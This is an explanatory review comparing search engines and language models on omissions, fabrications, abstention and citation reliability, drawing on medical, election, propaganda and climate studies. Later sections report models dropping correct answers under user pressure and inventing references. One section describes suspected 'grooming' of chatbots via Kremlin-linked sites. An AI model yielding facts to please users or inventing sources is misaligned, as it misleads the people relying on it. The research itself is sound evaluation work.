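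Robertson and colleagues would not have noticed that Google's warnings had disappeared if they had not saved their results pages. A single missing page proves little, though, because most pages that drop out of the results do so through ordinary turnover. In their data, only about 36% of the pages that Google returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared for it in March 2024, and about 34% of the March pages remained in September.

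All these checks require the user to suspect that a page is missing and to have a list of documents to check for gaps. A user can save an answer that a language model gives from memory, but the answer comes with no such list.

### Search engines that give false answers

A featured snippet is a passage from a web page that Google displays above the ordinary results as a direct answer to the query. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. A snippet appeared for 33% of them, an AI Overview for 84% and both for 22%. When both appeared, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show which was wrong.

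A snippet can mislead even if every word is accurate, because it omits the rest of the page. Only 7% of the snippets included any medical safeguard. Cutting a text short can even reverse its meaning. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to blame Antifa, a loose far-left movement. Newsweek's headline attributed the claim to far-right media. Golebiewski and boyd describe how search results cut the headline off after "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders", so readers saw a false claim with no attribution.

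AI Overviews appear on a search engine's page, but a language model writes them, so their false statements belong with the errors of language models. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* broke 7,583 overviews into 98,098 claims and found that 11.0% were inconsistent with the pages they cited. Some of those claims may have come from user-written pages that the researchers couldn't download. If all such claims were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

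A search engine can also mislead people by ranking false pages high. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested the common advice to look up a suspicious story online (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Nature, 2023). They showed Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether each was true. They took the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers as the correct answer. In four experiments, encouraging people to search made them more likely to call a false or misleading article true.

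| Experiment | Comparison | Increase in false articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | people encouraged to search and people not encouraged | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | the same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | as in 2, but 3 to 6 months after publication | 6.6 points |
| 4 | as in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |

Each increase is about a fifth of the original share. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

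The last three experiments in the table had no comparison group that judged the articles twice without searching, so judging the articles a second time may explain part of the change. The first experiment avoids this problem because it assigned people to groups at random. But its result is less certain, because the effect was only just statistically significant and was not significant when people rated the articles on a seven-point scale.

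A fifth experiment recorded what people saw on Google. The effect was concentrated among people whose results included lower-quality sources. This is consistent with a data void, where a new false story often has no credible page contradicting it but has already been copied by other unreliable sites. The link between poor results and false belief is only a correlation, because people chose their own search terms, and those inclined to believe a story may have searched differently.

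A companion paper, *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, also found that searching increased belief in both false and true news, but it came from the same team, so it isn't an independent replication. The experiments ran from late 2019 to 2022, according to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, so they describe Google before AI Overviews. In those searches, Google showed other people's false pages where credible ones were missing, but wrote nothing false itself.

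### Summaries that drop caveats and viewpoints

Language models also omit information, most clearly when they summarise a text. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted three changes that broaden a conclusion. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general. It might change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample seems to hold everywhere. Or it might turn a description into a recommendation.

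The odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. When simply asked for a summary of medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o gave a broad conclusion more often than the originals did, by 45 percentage points. When it was also told to avoid inaccuracies, the difference rose to 60 points. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and they didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Still, their examples show that omitting a qualification can turn a true statement about one trial into a false one about everybody.

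Summaries can also leave out whole viewpoints. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries consistently under-represented minority positions. Another model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters, at about 0.48.

Models can also omit perspectives when they write opinion pieces of their own. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), human book reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives the researchers identified, while reviews by five models on their ordinary settings covered between 28.5% and 43.4%. Every sentence in such a review could be true, so checking each one would not reveal the missing perspectives.

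### Omissions and fabrications in the same documents

Medicine has the best evidence on how the two failures compare, because doctors can check a summary against a patient's record. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, gave two models the notes on 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. Each model wrote the record of the senior doctor's first ward round. Three experienced emergency doctors then reviewed both these records and those written by the hospital's doctors, without knowing which were which.

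| Average number per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Hospital doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Other inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The models made about six times as many omissions as fabrications. They fabricated no more than the doctors, one of whom recorded giving drugs that the patient never received, but they omitted more than twice as much as the doctors did. The reviewers still gave DeepSeek's records the highest overall score for quality, slightly above the doctors' own. That score was also based on careful discussion of possible diagnoses, which DeepSeek did very well, but the result suggests that an expert can rate a polished text highly even when it omits important facts.

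Other medical studies mostly point the same way. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes that a model had written from transcripts of consultations. They found 191 unsupported sentences among the 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) and 1,712 omitted sentences among the 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%). Because these percentages have different denominators, it is easier to compare the counts per note, which were about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions. The unsupported sentences were more often serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment (44% against 17%), but there were still more serious omissions (286) than serious unsupported sentences (84). The published prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to add anything, which may have made omissions more common relative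 to unsupported sentences.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected doctors' comments on 147 summaries of patient records written by an AI tool. The doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or errors 5 times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note that the tool had summarised. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could take in only a few notes at once, so it probably omitted more than a current model would. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested five products that write notes from recorded consultations, and found that omissions made up 76.3% of all errors.

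Whether language models make more omissions or hallucinations depends on the task. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* classified 11,909 errors, of which 39.7% were omissions and 16.1% were hallucinations. Omissions made up 96.3% of the errors in complex medical reasoning, but hallucinations made up 64% of the errors in writing medical text. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that a Japanese hospital found 19 hallucinations and one omission when it used AI to draft discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients.

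Models that hallucinate less may omit more. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) asked coding assistants 15 questions about software projects and deducted points for both hallucinations and omissions. Apart from Grok 4, which did well overall, the models that hallucinated least had lower scores and lost most of their points for omissions. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence, but it fits the trade-off between fabrication and abstention, since a model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong.

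Omissions are also harder to find than false claims, because a reader can check each claim in a summary against the source but has no list of the claims that should be there. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to produce such a list for medical summaries. The program learned from 5,000 hospital admissions which sentences in a patient's notes doctors tend to carry over into their own summaries. For a new patient, it ranks the sentences in the notes by importance, and a language model then flags any of the top 100 that are missing from the AI-written summary. Two doctors reviewed the top ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as real omissions. The method requires the patient's full notes, and a person who asks a chatbot a question has no equivalent.

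### Chatbots and Kremlin-linked websites

Data voids also affect search-connected assistants, because they can only summarise pages that exist. In March 2025 the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suspected "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods so that models will learn them in training or find them through search.

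*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, tested this explanation against another, that chatbots cite such sites when they find nothing better. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known false claims that the press had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

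Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports, which gives it more credit than it deserves. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the 34 links, the obscure stories produced 20, and the widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers concluded that data voids explain the links better than grooming does, because successful grooming should have affected all kinds of questions.

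The result is good evidence that a gap in credible coverage makes these citations more likely. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, since both explanations could be true. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood has a better chance with a subject that nobody else has written about, and propagandists exploited search engines this way before chatbots existed. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. The test was also small, and only three of its 13 questions concerned well-covered claims. It shows where Pravda links turn up, but not whether anyone intended chatbots to find them.

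### What fills the gap

Search engines and language models can therefore both omit information and present false statements. In several medical studies, models omitted information far more often than they fabricated it. The two tools still differ in what usually appears in place of missing information.

When a search engine has no document that answers a query, it returns other documents that match the query's terms. These may be irrelevant, out of date or false, but each has an address and a publisher that the user can examine. If nothing matches, as with a random string of letters, the results page is empty and the user can see that the search failed.

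When a language model leaves something out, newly written text usually fills the gap. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) shows this in a simple case, where models name the authors on academic papers. Across 9,108 papers, models left out more real authors and invented more false ones as the papers became less well known, and the two rates rose almost together. The invented names made the lists look complete. When a summary leaves out a caveat, the omission can be hidden without any false statement, because the remaining sentences still follow on from one another.

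A model can also show that information is missing by declining to answer, but it doesn't do so reliably. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models with questions about things that were not in the documents they were given. With documents of about 32,000 tokens and each model on its best settings, only seven models invented an answer less than 10% of the time. The best, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.2% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 49.5%. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%.

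## Measured reliability of language models and search engines

To compare the reliability of search engines and language models, researchers have to ask both the same questions and count right, wrong and missing answers in the same way. Most studies test only language models, so they show how often the models make mistakes but not whether a search engine would have done better.

### Nine Chinese systems and 12,165 questions

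Between January and March 2026, Liu and colleagues collected answers to yes-or-no questions from three Chinese search engines, the AI summaries that appear on them, and three language models answering from memory. They simulated a "lazy" searcher who accepts the first definite answer on a results page. More than half of the questions asked about health, for example whether a temperature of 39.5 °C is a fever.

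| System | Right (end-to-end accuracy) | Wrong | No definite answer | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu search | 71.8% | 23.7% | 4.5% | 75.2% |
| Bing China search | 68.7% | 23.5% | 7.8% | 74.5% |
| Sogou search | 61.6% | 21.6% | 16.8% | 74.1% |
| Bing AI summaries | 61.3% | 21.2% | 17.5% | 74.3% |
| Baidu AI summaries | 58.4% | 20.7% | 20.9% | 73.8% |
| Sogou AI summaries | 56.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 74.2% |
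| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.3% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 73.2% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 47.9% | 17.2% | 34.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 33.7% | 9.0% | 57.3% | 78.9% |

(Subtracting the other two shares from 100% gives the share of wrong answers.)

Definite answers were right 73.2% to 78.9% of the time, so a user who got one had a similar chance of being misled by any of the tools. The share of questions that got a definite answer varied much more, from 95.5% for Baidu's search results to 42.7% for Qwen-Max. This explains most of the variation in end-to-end accuracy, which was 61.6% to 71.8% for the search engines, 56.3% to 61.3% for the AI summaries and 33.7% to 55.3% for the language models.

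This reverses the usual picture, in which a language model always has an answer and a search engine sometimes has none. The researchers told each model to reply "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", and to choose "Uncertain" if it lacked confidence or reliable information. They set no penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that simply maximised its score under ordinary grading would never have chosen "Uncertain". Qwen-Max chose it on 57.3% of the questions.

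A test that lists "uncertain" as one of three permitted replies doesn't show that models abstain without that prompt, which people chatting with a model rarely give. Permission to abstain isn't always enough, either. Alrajeh's models could also reply that they were unsure, but they still fabricated most of the articles they cited when asked directly about the Saudi law. Abstaining may be easier when it means choosing one of three words than it was in Alrajeh's test, where the obvious reply was an article number.

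Qwen-Max abstained on more than twice as many questions as DeepSeek-R1, but its definite answers were right only 5.7 percentage points more often. Whether abstaining this often is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does. Under ordinary grading, Qwen-Max ranks last of the nine systems. For a confidence threshold of 75%, Kalai and colleagues' formula deducts 3 points for each wrong answer. With that penalty, Qwen-Max ranks first with 6.7 points per 100 questions, Baidu's search results score 0.7, and all the other systems score below 0.

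### Questions whose answer is no

The accuracy figures make all nine systems look better than they are, because the right answer to 8,385 of the 12,165 questions was yes. A program that always answered yes would have an end-to-end accuracy of 68.9%, higher than that of every system in the table except Baidu search. The 3,780 questions whose right answer was no are therefore a better test of whether a system can tell true claims from false ones.

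| Conditional accuracy | Right answer is yes | Right answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines (lazy searcher) | over 88% | 32% to 45% |
| AI summaries | over 82% | below 60% |
| Language models | over 77% | below 65% |

Search engines did best on the yes questions and worst on the no questions, which they got right less than half the time. Reading more results didn't help much. The "diligent" searcher, who weighs three definite answers instead of one, did slightly better than the lazy one on the yes questions and about the same on the no questions.

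Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages support claims more often than they contradict them. Someone who searches for a remedy and a disease together will find pages that mention both, and people who believe in the remedy have more reason to write such pages than people who don't. The researchers also suspect that the language models tend to accept whatever the question assumes, but they tested neither explanation.

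The study's answer key is also less reliable than its size suggests. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models under test, read a web passage for each question and recorded whether the passage answered yes or no. An answer therefore counted as right if it agreed with the passage, even if the passage was wrong. This could favour the search engines, since they can return the page the passage came from. Three people reviewed 100 of these labels and reached a majority verdict on 97, but the researchers don't report how often that verdict matched the model's label.

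Three language models then judged whether each search result or AI summary meant yes, no or neither. Their judgement matched that of human reviewers for 80% of the sampled search results and 86% of the sampled AI summaries. With that much disagreement, a difference of one or two percentage points in conditional accuracy means little.

The language models had no access to search, and newer ones have since replaced them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came out in January 2025. The study is good evidence of what an earlier generation of models could answer from memory, but weaker evidence about current assistants that use search.

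### Comparisons in which language models did better

In *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025), Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put 150 health questions to four search engines and seven language models. The models answered about 80% correctly. The search engines scored lower, between 50% and 70%, often because many of their results didn't answer the question. The models' accuracy depended on how the researchers worded the prompt, and giving smaller models retrieved pages improved their accuracy by up to 30%.

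Abstention may explain part of the conflict with the Chinese study. If coin tosses had replaced DeepSeek-R1's "Uncertain" answers, its end-to-end accuracy would have risen from 55.3% to about 67.5%, close to that of Bing's search results. A ranking by end-to-end accuracy can therefore depend on whether the experimenter lets the models abstain. The studies also used different languages, models and questions. Results from other health studies conflict too. Liu and colleagues cite one on rosacea, a skin condition, in which search engines were more reliable than chatbots.

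Chatbots also did better than search engines in a test on foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the experiment, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in mid-July. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

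The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than the search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to challenge most of the stories for which they appeared.

NPR's comparison used a lenient standard for both tools. A search passed if at least one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the story uncritically, and a chatbot passed if any part of its answer challenged the story. A reader who stopped early could therefore still be misled by a chatbot's answer. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false report about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation had been found. NPR classed such answers as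 muddled and didn't count them as successful debunks.

All 30 of NPR's questions concerned false stories, so they resemble the "no" questions in the Chinese study, on which search engines were also weakest. The two studies therefore agree more than their overall rankings suggest. Search results work well when a claim is true and someone has written it down, but a chatbot is more likely to reject a false claim. AI summaries fit this pattern less well, because they did better than search results on the "no" questions in the Chinese study but worse in NPR's test. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat NPR's result as an overall error rate, but people do search for false stories when they are circulating.

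### Audits of assistants

In an audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to several assistants and grade the answers. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added questions of their own. Journalists graded the answers, which were in 14 languages.

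They found at least one significant issue in 45% of 2,709 answers to the shared questions. This figure includes problems other than false statements. The most common was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included giving no source or citing one that didn't support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%, and missing context 14%. Gemini raised the overall figure, because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with 24% or less for the other assistants.

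The assistants had the most trouble with changing events. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The assistants hardly ever declined to answer. Of 3,113 questions, including the broadcasters' own, they declined 17, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. Qwen-Max's rate was much higher, at 57.3%, but differences between the two tests could explain much of the gap. The assistants could search for an answer and did not have "Uncertain" as an option.

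The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it may have made correct sourcing harder. The graders worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were asked to use, and the EBU is campaigning for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their material. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the earlier study to 37%.

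Election rules are a harder test than general news because they differ between states and often change. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six assistants with web search available. It was produced for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, each assistant answered 20 questions about each of ten US states in both English and Spanish, giving 2,400 answers in total. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

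For the ordinary questions in English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% got the main point right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. About 6% were out of date and 6% were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models ranged from 61% to 66%. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers across all the models fell to 55%, and nearly two thirds of that drop came from answers that were incomplete or unclear rather than false.

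Some of the errors reflected old law. Every assistant said, in at least one of the two languages, that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope could disqualify a Pennsylvania mail-in ballot, although a court had ruled in 2025 that it could not. An old web page would mislead a search engine user in the same way, but the page might show its date.

Assistants seem to have given more complete answers when they searched. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the model had not searched for most of the uncited answers. This is only a correlation, but the Chinese models that had to answer from memory also scored low.

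The assistants did better with the leading questions, refuting the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones and affirming it in only 1% and 2%. Many of these claims came from old controversies that fact-checkers had already examined. The assistants did worse on less specific claims, and five of the six failed to refute one about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina. A language model graded the answers to the leading questions, and people checked a 5% sample. The researchers chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the figures probably overstate the national error rate.

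Another election audit found fewer false claims but many omissions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable factual error, and none did in January and February 2026. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. In Arizona, where at least nine people were running and others could still enter, every written answer on that race was incomplete.

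Google's error rate of zero in the second round is less impressive than it looks, because from about 2 February many of its responses to election queries were links with no written summary, and so made no claims that could be false. At least 79 of the 402 second-round responses had this format. The second round also covered three states instead of six, so the two rounds' error rates are not strictly comparable. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its reply mentioned both fewer hallucinations and making AI search more profitable. The reply is poor evidence of Google's motives, because language models can fabricate reasons as easily as other facts.

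The highest failure rates come from a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Audit | What counted | Share of answers |
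|---|---|---|
| EBU, all questions shared by broadcasters | at least one significant issue | 45% |
| EBU, the same answers | significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, ordinary questions in English | incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, the same answers | outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| States United, early 2026 | verifiable factual error | 0% |
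| States United, ChatGPT on candidates for governor | incomplete list | 88.9% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government, elections | at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, the same answers | failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

These figures range from 0% to 90% for broadly similar products. The questions and models differed, but so did the definition of a bad answer. A long answer also has more chances to fail than a short one. If an answer makes 20 separate claims and each has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are true is

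$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Only 2% of the claims were false, but about a third of such answers would contain an error. The higher figure is the risk for someone who relies on the whole answer rather than on a single fact from it.

None of these audits graded a search engine by the same rules. If graders had read ten linked articles in full and counted every error and missing qualification, few results pages would have passed. The audits are useful for comparing assistants and identifying their errors, but they aren't evidence that people should go back to search engines.

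### Answers that change with the day and the user

Most auditors ask each question once, so their results can't show whether the chatbot would give the same answer again. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the responses to 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

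Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims surrounding the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent from one time to the next, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Search results change too, but a reader who saved a page's address can usually return to it. If a chatbot's answer changes from one day to the next, the user has no source document for the earlier answer unless the chatbot linked to one.

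The wording of a question also affects what an answer leaves out, so people who don't know to ask about an exception may not be told of it. De la Fuente and colleagues give an example from Utah, where voters have to write four digits of an identification number on a mail-in ballot, but officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. Of the assistants' 12 answers to a question specifically about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Across three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained that a ballot could count without them.

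A user can also talk an assistant out of a correct answer. UNESCO and University College London tested this for a report on climate information, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), they tested up to 33 models in 13 languages, and the best models answered most questions correctly but often abandoned established facts when a user disagreed. Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly.

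Researchers tested how 15 models respond to disagreement by obtaining factual answers and then challenging them repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) cites University College London's account that every model eventually adopted a user's incorrect view. This doesn't mean that every model gave up every correct answer, and one concession after many challenges is less worrying than one after a single objection. Still, a score of 90% on neutral questions is weak evidence of how accurately a model would answer a determined sceptic.

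This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy, and search engines have a similar problem. Someone who types a claim as a query gets pages that match its words, which may explain why the search engines did poorly on questions whose correct answer was no. But a search engine doesn't rewrite those pages when the reader objects to them.

Asking again can also improve an answer. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online information at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better response when he asks a chatbot to try again and look at the evidence and sources. Unlike the challenges in the climate study, his request doesn't indicate which answer he wants.

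### People using a chatbot and people using search

The tests described so far measure the accuracy of what a tool displays. What people learn from the tool can differ in accuracy, because they still have to ask for the right thing, understand the reply and decide whether to believe it.

Bean and colleagues measured that difference in a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used any source they liked, as they might at home.

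| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than those who chose their own sources. Many described only some of the symptoms to the model, so it worked from a worse description than the researchers had given it. Even when the model suggested a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answers.

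A simple model shows how such losses build up. Suppose that a user needs to describe the problem adequately, the model then has to answer correctly, and the user has to recognise and accept the answer:

$$P(\text{user is right}) = P(\text{good description}) \times P(\text{model is right}) \times P(\text{user accepts the answer})$$

Here the second probability applies to cases with a good description, and the third to cases where the model is also right. With invented values of 75%, 90% and 50%, the user is right about 34% of the time, even though the model is right in 90% of cases with a good description. A better model would raise only the second probability, and even a perfect one would bring the result to just 37.5%.

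The calculation leaves out people who reach the right answer without the model's help. A user who knows the subject can reject a false answer, or check it and find the right one, and so may do better than the model alone. A search engine's score can differ from its users' scores for similar reasons. The lazy and diligent searchers in Liu and colleagues' study follow fixed rules, but a real person can distrust a website, rephrase a query or stop reading.

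In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, randomly assigned people to talk to a language model or search the internet themselves. Across trials with 2,858 participants, both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, to about the same extent. This held across the political issues, models and prompting strategies the researchers tested.

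That result also differs from Aslett and colleagues' finding that encouraging people to search made them more likely to believe false news. The results may differ because Aslett's participants were mostly judging articles a few days old, while established political issues have had years of coverage.

Melumad and Yun (2025) measured how deeply people learned, not whether their beliefs were accurate. In seven experiments, more than 10,000 participants learned about an everyday subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read summaries felt they had learned less deeply, and their advice was less detailed, less original and less likely to persuade readers.

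This happened even when the summary and the links contained the same core facts, and adding links to the summary didn't remove the effect. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the work of opening pages, comparing them and putting the information together, which people who read a summary don't have to do. Their finding is compatible with the results of the political trials, since a person can come to a correct belief without learning enough to explain it to someone else.

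The medical and political trials are harder to reconcile, but their participants had different tasks. In the medical trial, participants had to notice which symptoms mattered and report them to get useful help. A person asking about a political issue can get a relevant answer by naming the subject, because the answer doesn't depend on facts that only the user knows. The medical measure of success was also stricter, because it required identifying a particular condition rather than moving closer to the truth on a set of statements. If this explanation is right, a chatbot is most likely to match a search engine on questions that a user can state completely, and a model's score when tested alone is least informative where the user has to supply much of the needed information.

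## What a citation adds, and what a primary source adds

A reader who can't tell whether an answer is right can follow its links. How much that helps depends on whether the cited source exists, whether the reader can open it, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is right. A grounded answer, meaning one whose links fully support it, can still be false because the source may be mistaken.

### References to works that do not exist

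A language model can fabricate a source as easily as a fact. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the case and points to a public database of later ones, maintained by Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris. The database held an estimated 712 court decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Most involve people who represent themselves.

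The database counts decisions, so it misses false citations that no judge noticed or wrote about. Charlotin explains that it also includes some decisions in which somebody alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The count could rise because judges have become more watchful, even if people filed no more false citations than before.

Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can check millions of reference lists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers compared each title with two large databases of academic work, cleaned up the titles that didn't match, and looked up those still unmatched on Google Scholar. Some references had failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier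 failure rate.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three sites that host papers before peer review. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues found far fewer in another audit, published as a letter to The Lancet in 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives their total as 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives it as 4,406, probably because two digits were swapped. Topaz and colleagues found that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025,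 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Both audits show a steep rise in invented references, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. The Lancet audit probably missed many, because it checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and an invented reference often has no working identifier. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole excess to language models, so their estimate would be too high if references became harder to match after 2022 for any other reason.

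A smaller count avoids this problem because people verified each case. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined the literature on computing education. Software flagged 464 suspicious references, and the researchers confirmed that 30 were fabricated. In the proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a leading conference in the field, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 paired the title of a real paper with entirely wrong authors, so checking titles alone would have missed it.

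People cited nonexistent works before chatbots existed. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) traced one such reference to papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar creates records for works that other papers cite, even when it has found no copy of the work, so a search for a nonexistent paper can return an entry that looks like confirmation. A reader who wants to know whether a source exists has to open it, or at least find it in the journal or court record where it should be.

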